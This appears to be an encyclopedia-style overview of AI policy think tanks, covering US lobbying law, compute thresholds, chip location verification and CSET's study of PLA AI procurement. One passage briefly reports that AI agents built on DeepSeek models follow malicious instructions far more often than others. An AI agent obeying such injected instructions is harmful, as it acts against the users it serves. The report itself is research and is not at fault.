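# AI governance think tanks and policy research organizations

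## What is an AI policy research organization?

An AI policy research organization studies how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence (AI) and tries to inform the people who make those decisions. Some have a few dozen staff and study only AI. Others are older defense, economics or foreign affairs institutes that have added AI to their subjects. They publish reports, respond to government requests for comment, testify before legislatures and brief officials in private. Several also train people who later take jobs in government or at AI companies.

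An AI policy research organization is usually called a think tank, meaning an organization that produces research and analysis to inform public policy. In Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (2016), the political scientist James McGann reviewed attempts to define the term and found no consensus. A broad definition includes interest groups and regulatory agencies, while a narrow one excludes organizations that are widely called think tanks. The main difficulty is whether to require independence. American writers often do, yet RAND, one of the best-known think tanks in the world, has been funded mainly by government contracts, and German and Dutch think tanks often have close ties to political parties. A worldwide directory, described in On Think Tanks' *How have we defined which organisations to include?*, disregards structure and includes any organization that does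 research and uses evidence to influence policy.

It seems better to treat an organization's independence as a matter of degree. That degree depends largely on who chooses the questions it studies and who funds its research.

### Five kinds of organization

Older classifications rely on these two facts. In *The changing world of think tanks*, Weaver (1989) described three models: the "university without students", the contract researcher and the advocacy tank. McGann counted seven types, but five are enough for AI policy.

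The first is the university center, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in Washington in early 2019. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, its agenda comes partly from policymakers' questions and partly from gaps that its staff notice. Foundations and individuals fund the center, and one funder gives far more than the rest.

Independent nonprofits, such as GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) in London and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in the United States, are not part of a university or ministry. Their own directors and researchers choose what to study. In 2025, for example, a GovAI researcher estimated that a data center costs about the same to build and run in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States. The money comes from philanthropic donors, who decide which institutes to keep funding.

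RAND is the standard example of a contract research organization. It says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics. Most of those clients are governments. Four of its units are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), research bodies that the US government pays for and an outside organization runs. According to RAND, the Department of Homeland Security sponsors one and the Department of War, formerly Defense, sponsors the other three. RAND says in *How We're Funded* that it uses gifts for questions too big, too complex or too new for its clients. In contract research, the agency that orders a study often decides whether anyone else may read it.

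An advocacy-oriented institute starts from a settled outlook, such as support for free markets or civil rights, and works on questions where that outlook has something to offer. Donors who share the outlook fund it. Such institutes can do original research, although McGann's chapter for Brookings repeats the overly harsh view that they only put a spin on other people's. For example, Public Citizen, a consumer group that falls between an advocacy-oriented institute and a campaign group, counted AI lobbyists using federal lobbying disclosures for 2020 to 2025. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) reports the count and ends by calling on Congress to regulate AI.

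The last type is a research organization inside government, such as the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the US Congress. It answers questions from members, committees and their staff. Taxpayers fund it, and much of its advice is confidential.

Few organizations follow only one model. RAND takes philanthropic money, CSET answers officials' questions without a contract, and GovAI advises AI companies on their safety policies and lends researchers to government departments. Weaver warned long ago that combining models is difficult because each has its own internal tensions.

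### Lobbyists, campaigners and election committees

All five kinds want to affect policy, but so do organizations that are not think tanks, such as lobbying firms, campaign groups and political action committees (PACs). Clients pay a lobbying firm to promote a position they already hold, and the firm succeeds when a vote or a rule goes their way. RAND also works for paying clients, but they are supposed to be paying for an answer they do not yet have. A campaign group starts with a demand and tries to rally the public behind it, using research as one tool among many. A PAC collects money and spends it to elect or defeat candidates, and needs no research.

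In principle, a policy research organization differs from a campaign group in that it gathers evidence before taking a position. Outsiders can seldom observe that order in practice. If an institute's findings never embarrass its donors, the research may be honest and happen to suit them, or the institute may be a campaign group citing research to support positions it already held. The legal tests in the US concern what an organization communicates and to whom, not whether its evidence came before its position.

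### What US law counts as lobbying

Most American think tanks are 501(c)(3) organizations, named after the section of the tax code that exempts them. They pay no tax on their income, and their donors can deduct their donations. In return, they may not make lobbying a substantial part of their work or take any part in an election campaign for or against a candidate. Justin Chung, an attorney at the Congressional Research Service, explains both limits in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025).

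Lobbying here has a narrower sense than in ordinary speech. It means trying to influence legislation, whether in Congress, a state legislature or a local council. Actions by executive agencies and courts do not count as legislation, as the IRS, the US tax agency, explains. The details are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*. A communication is direct lobbying only if it

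1. goes to a legislator, a legislative employee or, where the main purpose is to influence legislation, another official who may help to shape it;
2. refers to specific legislation, which includes a proposal that nobody has yet introduced; and
3. reflects a view on that legislation.

Grass-roots lobbying goes to the public instead, and must also encourage people to act, for instance by asking them to write to their senator.

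In one of the regulation's examples, an organization sends an agency a full set of proposed rules for carrying out a new statute, which does not count as lobbying. This matters a great deal for AI because much of American AI policy consists of executive action. A think tank can urge the Commerce Department to adopt a particular restriction on chip exports, and even propose the wording, without lobbying under tax law. Disclosure law is broader, and commercial lobbyists do report their contacts with the White House.

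The regulation exempts "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", even on a pending bill. A nonpartisan study may take a side if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion, and if the organization does not distribute it only to people on one side. The regulation gives the example of a bill to ban a pesticide. A study can conclude that the pesticide is extremely harmful, call the bill much needed, and even name the undecided senators on the committee, and still be exempt. It loses the exemption if it adds one sentence telling readers to write to those senators.

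Testimony against a bill counts as lobbying when an organization submits it on its own initiative, but technical advice that a committee requests in writing does not. The exceptions for requested advice and for information that leaves the judgment to the reader both appear to rest on the idea that such information serves the public in a way that pressure does not. The rules are fairly generous, and a capable institute can argue for a bill at length without its work counting as lobbying.

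How much real lobbying a 501(c)(3) may do is less clear. Under the default test the IRS weighs all the circumstances, including staff time and money. It has never published a threshold, and Political Law Briefing (2026) points out that the decided cases do not even measure the same thing: some turn on the share of spending, others on the share of activity. Charities other than churches and private foundations can choose a numerical test instead, with a sliding scale that the agency lays out in *Measuring lobbying activity*. The allowance is 20 percent of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next, and 5 percent of everything beyond that, up to a ceiling of $1 million. Take a charity with a budget of $11.9 million, which is what GovAI spent in 2025. If it chose this test it could spend

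$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + 5% × $10,400,000 = $745,000

a year on lobbying, and a quarter of that sum on the grass-roots kind. Above the limit it would owe a 25 percent tax on the excess, and if it normally spent more than one and a half times the limit it would lose its exemption. Oddly, given how much certainty the choice buys, fewer than 2 percent of eligible charities had made it, on a 2012 estimate that Chung cites. Private foundations, which pay for much think-tank research, face a harsher rule, a 20 percent tax on nearly any lobbying expenditure.

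A group that wants to lobby more can set up a sister organization under section 501(c)(4), the category for "social welfare" groups. The sister organization may lobby without limit in support of its purpose, and may do some election work if that is not its main activity. Its donors generally get no tax deduction. The Supreme Court endorsed this arrangement in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), holding that Congress may decline to subsidize lobbying, partly because a group can put its other work in a separate charity. One reason to set up both organizations early is that a charity that loses its status through too much lobbying cannot then become a 501(c)(4).

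The two organizations must still be careful about what they share. If the charity publishes a one-sided report on a bill and its sister organization soon mails it out with an appeal to call Congress, the charity's spending on the report in the six months before the mailing can later count as grass-roots lobbying under the Code of Federal Regulations. This doesn't apply if the charity prepared the report mainly for a purpose other than lobbying. The best protection is to circulate the report widely beforehand without the appeal.

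Charities in England and Wales may campaign for changes in law or policy that would support their charitable purposes, but the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* (2022) forbids them to make this their continuing and sole activity. They also may not exist for a political purpose or support a political party or candidate.

### What the organizations study

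A few terms recur in nearly all of these organizations' writing. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialized chips, that developers use to train and run models. It appeals to policymakers because it is easier to measure than danger. A law can apply to every model trained with more than a stated amount of compute, although nobody can be sure that the amount tracks the risk. GovAI's researchers have forecast how many models will pass various thresholds by 2028. Because the chips are physical goods, governments can also restrict where they go. Export controls require a license to sell certain goods abroad, or forbid the sale, and the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since 2022. A safety framework is a company's own policy on which model capabilities are too risky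 without stated safeguards. Preemption is a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. It became a major dispute in 2025, when an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI failed and President Trump pursued the same goal by executive order in December.

### A short history, and a sense of scale

The field is young. GovAI began at the University of Oxford in about 2016. Its director recalls in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the most impressive AI systems at the time played Go and Atari games and were "more or less toys". CSET followed in 2019 with much more funding and a focus on national security, and later announced a grant that took its funding past $100 million over five years. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, legislators who had never thought about AI wanted briefings. The field has kept growing since. Applications for GovAI's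 three-month fellowships nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 9,700 to 18,000, for 81 places. After Donald Trump returned to the White House in 2025, policymakers in Washington wanted to hear more about competition with China and building data centers, and less about regulation.

Companies had also taken an interest in AI policy. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 1,332 people who lobbied the federal government on AI issues in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The number of clients they worked for rose from 304 to 1,024. Because one lobbyist often serves several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of lobbyist and client. There were 6,110 pairings in 2025, and companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of them. Unions, universities and advocacy organizations accounted for the rest.

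These figures include lobbyists who reported work on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles even once in the year, and most of them also lobbied on other issues. The search also missed filings with vaguer wording, such as "energy infrastructure". Tanglis and O'Grady blame the surge for having "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but a count of lobbyists cannot establish that because it does not measure their effect on legislators.

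The count is still useful as a measure of relative size. The US Chamber of Commerce alone had 91 lobbyists reporting work on AI issues in 2025, while GovAI, one of the larger institutes devoted to AI policy, finished that year with 40 full-time staff, including visiting researchers. According to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025. That was about eleven times GovAI's budget that year.

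## What do the specialist institutes GovAI and IAPS do?

GovAI's founders believed that progress in AI would probably transform the world within a few decades, which was a speculative premise in 2016. The group was then a research program inside the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that studied threats to human survival. Its first director, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, set out the questions to research in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). One part of the agenda covered what the technology might be able to do and how soon. The part on politics covered how states and companies would compete over AI and whether they could reach agreements that held. The last part, on "ideal governance", covered what people should want from such agreements. Dafoe concentrated on extreme outcomes, among them war between great powers and AI systems that nobody controls. Much of the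 document consists of open questions, which reflected the state of the field in 2018.

GovAI left the university in 2021 and became a nonprofit, and Dafoe moved to DeepMind. It then operated for some years under Effective Ventures, a charity that handled legal and financial business for several projects, which is presumably why GovAI calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organization. In April 2025 it moved its main office from Oxford to King's Cross, the London district where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. It ran its first fellowship in Washington that October, and at the start of 2026 it was setting up an office there for the fellows and a growing number of resident researchers.

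GovAI almost doubled its spending in 2025, and about 60 percent of that year's spending went to staff. Its full-time headcount grew by about a third, and its research team grew from 11 to 17.

Training is a large part of the institutes' work. Each GovAI fellow carries out a supervised research project. In 2025, GovAI accepted fewer than one in 200 fellowship applicants. About 60 percent of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish, but people who get through such a selective process might well have found those jobs anyway. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes an alumni survey in which the average respondent thought the program had sped up their career by a year. This is encouraging, but people are poor at judging how their careers would have gone otherwise.

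### What GovAI's researchers produce

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), written for GovAI by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts how many models will pass this and other thresholds. It estimates with 90 percent confidence that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed one ten times higher. The number of new models crossing a fixed threshold is also forecast to rise every year. A law that instead covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far would capture about 14 to 16 models a year, according to the median forecast. A legislature that wants to supervise only the most advanced models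 therefore needs a threshold tied to the largest training run, or must keep raising a fixed one.

GovAI's risk management team works on AI companies' safety frameworks. Companies mostly check their own compliance with these frameworks, but Aidan Homewood and colleagues considered how an outsider could do it in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The reviewer would judge only whether a company keeps the promises in its framework, so a company that had promised very little could get a perfect score. The company would also have to show the reviewer confidential records and risk embarrassment if the result is bad. The paper sets out a minimal option and more demanding ones for each practical choice, such as who does the review and how much they publish.

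Other GovAI researchers looked at clauses that let a company relax its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model without them. They found these clauses concerning because, if several companies have one, a single careless release can lead all of them to relax their safeguards.

The work on US policy deals more with commercial questions. For GovAI, Amelia Michael compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in the United States and the United Arab Emirates in December 2025, when American cloud companies were increasingly interested in building in the Emirates. The totals were similar. The United States has cheaper energy, a climate better suited to data centers and an established industry, but construction costs more there and permits take longer. If the estimate is right, something other than cost is drawing companies to the Gulf, and subsidies or the hope of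 further business are likely candidates. Michael calls the figures provisional, since nobody had yet built a data center of that size in the Emirates, and the model leaves out how long a large site waits for a grid connection.

GovAI's economists helped to run a randomized trial in which AI tools raised productivity by 34 to 140 percent on most of the legal tasks tested. Its threat modeling team built a model of bioterrorism risk and helped to survey experts and forecasters about AI and epidemics. The survey showed that language models had already passed capability levels that the experts had not expected until after 2030. A group working on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as buying goods online, proposes shared "agent infrastructure" outside the agents, such as a protocol that ties each agent to an identifiable user so that someone is accountable for what it does.

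Little of this resembles the third part of Dafoe's agenda, though a few papers on sharing AI's wealth between countries come closest. GovAI now spends more of its time on questions that officials or companies already have to answer, and one of its directors helped draft the EU's code of practice as a vice-chair.

### Why IAPS chose compute

Rethink Priorities, a California-based think tank, launched IAPS in 2023. According to IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, its mission was to reduce the risks of developing and deploying advanced AI. IAPS now says that it works where AI, national security and geopolitics meet, and that it also wants to help protect innovation. Its three teams work on threats from frontier AI, on compute, and on competition and cooperation between countries.

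IAPS describes itself as fiscally sponsored by Rethink Priorities and is still not a separate charity. Rethink Priorities takes legal responsibility for IAPS, runs its operations and oversees it through its own board, so any lobbying by IAPS would presumably count toward Rethink Priorities' overall limit.

IAPS compares compute to oil and steel capacity in earlier periods because compute is scarce, controlled by a few suppliers, and in demand for both military and economic purposes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper that GovAI researchers helped write, adds that data and algorithms are much harder to detect, withhold or measure than compute. It also warns that badly designed controls could damage privacy and concentrate power.

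Export controls put this idea into practice, but they work only if chips stay where exporters send them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense think tank, collaborated with IAPS on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which concludes that smuggling to China has probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly. CNAS estimated that about 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), but the true figure could be anywhere from tens of thousands to a million. Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and disappears. The Bureau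 of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls for the Commerce Department, cannot reliably tell where a chip is after the first sale.

### How location verification works

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed a remedy in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). Satellite positioning (GPS) would be the obvious way to find a chip, but researchers have faked its signals with about $200 worth of equipment, and the signals often fail to get through the walls of a data center. Brass and Aarne rely on the time a message takes to travel. The check runs as follows:

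1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret cryptographic key. Nvidia's advanced chips already have one.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and starts a clock.
3. The chip uses its key to sign a reply and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
5. The landmark works out the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

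That distance is

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the message traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the landmark. Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and a Malaysian company bought the chip. China's coast is more than 1,800 kilometers away, so the chip is not in China. It could still be in Thailand or at sea. Several landmarks would narrow the area, but catching smuggling only requires ruling out the forbidden countries.

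A slow reply proves much less, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. Brass and Aarne found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, roughly the same as one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A chip that replies slowly may be legal, but officials cannot confirm that without investigating further.

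The distance limit depends on the signal speed assumed. Most internet traffic runs through glass fiber, in which light covers only about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so the same 10-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers. Brass and Aarne use the fiber speed in their example. A message from a data center in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach one in Osaka, so a chip with that delay must be within 933 kilometers of Osaka, which rules out China. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which only places the chip within 4,848 kilometers of Osaka, so officials would have reason to investigate.

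The fiber speed is less secure, because a smuggler with a satellite or radio link could in principle send signals faster. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, but using that speed expands the circle for the Tokyo chip to about 1,400 kilometers, which just includes Shanghai. A chip that is where it should be then fails the test. Brass and Aarne suspect that this could happen to more than half of correctly located chips. The best solution is to place more landmarks, closer to the chips.

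Estimates of how many servers are needed have grown. In 2024 Brass and Aarne estimated that several dozen at most would be enough, each costing $2,000 to $6,500 a year after setup, and that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million over several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is still small compared with the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for BIS for 2027, according to Avellar (2026) in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The government may not need to buy servers, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used Google cloud servers.

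### Can a smuggler cheat?

The easiest trick is to delay the chip's replies, but a delay only makes the chip look farther away. It therefore doesn't work against a system that checks only whether the chip replied quickly enough. Delays work better against systems that try to pinpoint a location. In one experiment that Brass and Aarne cite, added delays moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometers with a 74 percent chance of going undetected.

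Speeding up the replies is harder. A smuggler can rent a private fiber line that avoids the detours and queues of the public internet. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 kilometers apart, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. But light travels no faster in a private cable than in a public one, so the line could not make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Kuala Lumpur. It could help disguise the location of a chip just across a border, where the method already has trouble telling the two countries apart.

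The secret key is a more serious weakness. If a smuggler can copy it out of the chip, an ordinary computer in Malaysia can impersonate the chip while the chip itself works in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical quirks instead, and they re-identified up to 100 percent of them in small tests. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the key is a tiny part of the chip and difficult to remove. A government laboratory could perhaps do it, but since every chip has a different key, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to do it 10,000 times, which should make large shipments much less attractive.

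Specialists also disagree about how soon a secure version could be ready. IAPS has suggested as little as six months, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates the software version as feasible in the near term. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two to four years, because manufacturers might have to design new chips. According to that paper, current chips are probably too weakly protected against an owner reinstalling an older version of their built-in software. The basic measurement is no longer in much doubt. Nvidia has built software that infers which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder, which cites Reuters. Smugglers can avoid this check, however, because customers choose whether to install the software.

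Even a perfect system would miss some chips. Avellar says the method provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and recommends it as an initial check, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Rental is a bigger gap, since IAPS itself warns that Chinese developers already rent large amounts of American computing power in data centers outside China. Because those chips are where they are supposed to be, they would pass every location check.

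### The political objections

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". CNAS and several newspapers have gathered evidence that is hard to reconcile with his claim. Nvidia's argument about trust is better, since foreign customers may not want chips that report to an American server, and Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of its products. Critics compare the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for encryption hardware with a built-in way for law enforcement to read messages.

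Supporters reply that a landmark measures only roughly how far away a chip is, not what work it is doing. The Chip Security Act, a proposed bill, would require location checks on exported AI chips. According to the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, companies would hold the data and report to the government only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This answers the comparison with the Clipper Chip well enough but is less convincing about what might come later. Brass and Aarne discuss "region locking", which would disable or slow down a chip whose location the system cannot verify, and a foreign buyer could reasonably call that a kill switch.

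Chipmakers also worry about losing sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association and the trade group TechNet wrote to Congress in July 2025 to object to "burdensome" tracking requirements and ask for a feasibility study first. If American chips come with surveillance and Huawei's do not, some countries may buy from Huawei, although its chips were still well behind in quality and volume. IAPS expects tracking to help sales, because Washington has less reason to ban exports to whole countries with a smuggling problem if exporters can show where their chips are.

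Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. In December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a 25 percent fee. A system for detecting chips in China is less useful when some of them are there with US permission. It would still matter for any better chips that remain banned, which smugglers have the most reason to want.

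### The Institute for Law and AI

The Institute for Law & AI specializes in the legal questions that proposals like these raise, such as whether an agency already has the authority to impose a rule or needs a new statute. It grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025 and has separate teams for American law, EU law and longer-range ideas. It also advises legislatures and drafts model bills, and its director, Christoph Winter, gave legal advice on the EU's code of practice.

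In June 2025, when Congress was considering a budget bill that included a moratorium on state AI laws, the institute's lawyers briefed congressional staff on whether the bill could lawfully include it. They thought the moratorium raised serious problems under the Byrd Rule, which lets senators strike provisions that have little to do with the budget. The longer-range team is best known for "law-following AI", the proposal that developers should build AI systems to refuse illegal actions even when a user orders them. The idea is attractive, but someone would have to decide what the system should do when lawyers disagree about what the law forbids.

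Winter argues that governments have too few people and too little money to do this work themselves. In the Institute for Law & AI's 2025 report, he says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing AI models, has an annual budget of roughly $10 million. GovAI alone spent more than that in the same year.

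## How do CSET and the foreign-policy think tanks treat AI as a security question?

Georgetown's CSET and Washington's foreign-policy institutes usually start with rivalry between states. They ask which countries AI will make stronger, militarily and economically, which for American institutes mostly means comparing the United States with China. GovAI and IAPS, by contrast, worry about what advanced AI could do regardless of who builds it.

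Treating AI as a security question turns many subjects that look like trade or education policy into security policy. These include chip exports, immigration (because a country needs skilled researchers), and the leak of technology abroad through companies and universities. According to CSET's annual report for 2025, CSET answered a government request for information on high-skilled immigration that year, and its analyst William Hannas testified to a Senate committee about how China acquires American technology.

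### The argument and its critics

In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026), a former State Department adviser now at CNAS, makes one of the strongest cases that Chinese AI is a security threat. A 2017 law requires every organization and citizen in China to help the intelligence services, so in his view no company can refuse when the Communist Party asks for its technology. The same researchers and chips can serve the economy, the army and the censors. At least seven Chinese developers now make very capable models and release them with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Foreign companies that build on these models may come to depend on China and expose their data to Chinese intelligence.

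American officials can influence which chips China gets, even though they cannot change Chinese law. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that US policy since 2022 has been to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in AI by restricting China's access to advanced chips. According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), the controls have left China short of computing power. Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage through unauthorized distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones.

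Some of Remler's evidence is about carelessness more than party control. He reports that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models. That is a serious flaw, but an American company could be just as careless, and Remler accepts that any capable system without safeguards poses some of the same risks.

Critics say that talk of a race makes AI more dangerous, because a government that expects its rival to skip precautions has a reason to skip them first. They add that it lets politicians oppose any proposed rule on discrimination or children's safety by saying it would help China. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the competition with China isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing. They point out that President Trump rescinded basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies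 as one of his first acts in office, and that the White House later called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race".

Many security specialists dislike the race metaphor too. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), which CNAS republished, rejects comparisons with the Manhattan Project because AI has no clear endpoint. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, including one to bring AI into the economy while managing the disruption. In CSET's *CyberAI* research line, Andrew Lohn argued in September 2026 that winning guarantees no benefit unless someone can explain how better AI would lead to profit or military victory. Remler and his colleague Jacob Stokes urged Trump to talk to Xi Jinping about military AI so that the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents.

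Some security arguments favor domestic regulation. When Congress considered blocking state AI laws in 2025, three CSET analysts wrote that a moratorium could endanger national security, because the country needs institutions for governing AI and the states were already building them.

So a security analyst need not favor developing AI recklessly fast. The reply is less convincing about which problems get attention. An institute that studies China will spend little time on an unfair hiring algorithm in Ohio, and a politician will remember one race more easily than five. Remler complains of the opposite, that researchers and regulators have concentrated so heavily on American companies that Chinese developers escape scrutiny.

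### CSET's people and tools

CSET describes itself as the first think tank in Washington to work entirely on security and emerging technology. Its founding director in 2019 was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. He moved to the White House in 2021, according to the Longterm Wiki, and later became president of RAND. Dewey Murdick was CSET's director until September 2025, according to the center's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. His successor, Helen Toner, had helped found CSET and had earlier studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing. She was still interim director when she testified to the Senate in April 2026, but CSET's *Helen Toner* profile now lists her as executive director.

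From the start, CSET hired data scientists and people who read Chinese, so it can use records that most American analysts cannot read or would not have time to read. Its data team runs the Emerging Technology Observatory, a set of public tools. One of them, the Map of Science, groups the world's research into clusters to show what scientists are working on. Another, the Supply Chain Explorer, shows where China has learned to make its own chips and where the United States still leads. In 2025 the center added PATHWISE, which shows where cyber and AI workers train and where employers want them. Its next large project, ATLAS, will use language models to extract details from scientific papers and spot emerging fields.

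### Who sells AI to China's military?

CSET's most prominent study of 2025 concerns the suppliers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Most announce the winner of a competition and name up to three bidders, while the rest announce purchases from a single supplier. About three-quarters include a price. CSET had already studied PLA purchases from 2020, but McFaul and colleagues believe this is the largest dataset of its kind used in a public study.

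Armies buy a great deal that has nothing to do with AI, so the team had to sort the notices:

1. They searched for Chinese keywords such as "machine learning" and "swarm".
2. They compared each project title with longer lists of words that suggest AI or suggest something else.
3. They asked an OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1 mini, whether the notice met their definition of "AI-related".
4. If the title check and the model agreed, they accepted the result. If not, a person read the notice and decided.

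The same model then extracted the winner, bidders and prices, and staff checked some of its work by hand. The definition is broad enough to include data collection and hardware that may use AI, and the words that count toward AI in a title include "server" and "experiment", so some of these contracts are probably for fairly ordinary computing.

At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, after crediting each subsidiary's contracts to its parent. They classified these suppliers mainly by what the suppliers' own websites said. They counted companies that reported state ownership as state-owned enterprises, and universities and laboratories as research institutions unless a state-owned enterprise ran them. They called all other companies "nontraditional vendors".

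| Type of supplier | Number | Total value of contracts with a stated price | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the money. The old defense conglomerates still lead, and the largest, China Electronics Technology Group, won 90 contracts on its own. But the newcomers now win work that used to be closed to them. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010, and one, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA a complete combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a whole weapon system.

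The Australian Strategic Policy Institute keeps a register that rates Chinese universities by their defense ties. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, the register rated 14 as medium or low risk and omitted another eight. One of the eight, Beijing University of Technology, won three contracts, including one for hardware that helps swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together, but a foreign university vetting it as a partner would have found no warning in the register.

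### What procurement notices cannot show

Public notices omit classified purchases, so nobody can tell what share of the PLA's AI spending the study covers. The contracts with a stated price total $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. The notices also don't show whether the product worked or any soldier used it.

The study's reliance on self-reporting is a bigger problem. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that has links to the state sector and was blacklisted by the US government in 2019, until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were its own executives. The study still counts iFlytek Digital as nontraditional because the company does not report a state owner. Another nontraditional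 vendor, Sichuan Tengden, took large investments from two regional governments. Nontraditional vendors therefore aren't necessarily private, and McFaul and colleagues say many of them almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

The evidence about competition is also thin. Each of the three groups won a little over 60 percent of the contracts for which it is listed as a bidder, which McFaul and colleagues say challenges the idea that state-owned enterprises face few rivals. But each notice names at most three bidders, so many losing bids must be missing, as McFaul and colleagues acknowledge. The real success rates could be much lower and quite different from one another.

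The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this an increase of 16 percent, but on their own figures it is 20 percent. They cannot compare the full years because some records from early 2023 are missing.

China's official strategy of "military-civil fusion" aims to open defense work to civilian companies. McFaul and colleagues say in their report that it is unclear whether the strategy caused the trends they found. In *Foreign Policy*, McFaul and Bresnick went further, writing that fusion was "no longer an aspiration in Beijing" but a reality. The data support only the narrower claim that the PLA buys AI from a wide range of companies and universities, including some that foreigners had considered civilian.

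That is still awkward for Washington, because the vast majority of these vendors and institutions face no US sanctions. Officials could blacklist them one at a time, which would be slow, or cut ties with Chinese science altogether, which would also end useful collaborations. Bresnick warned in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* of "momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy". After a congressional report in 2024, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua. The concern about those two Chinese universities was reasonable, since Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 of the contracts and Tsinghua won seven, but it does not justify cutting off universities that won none.

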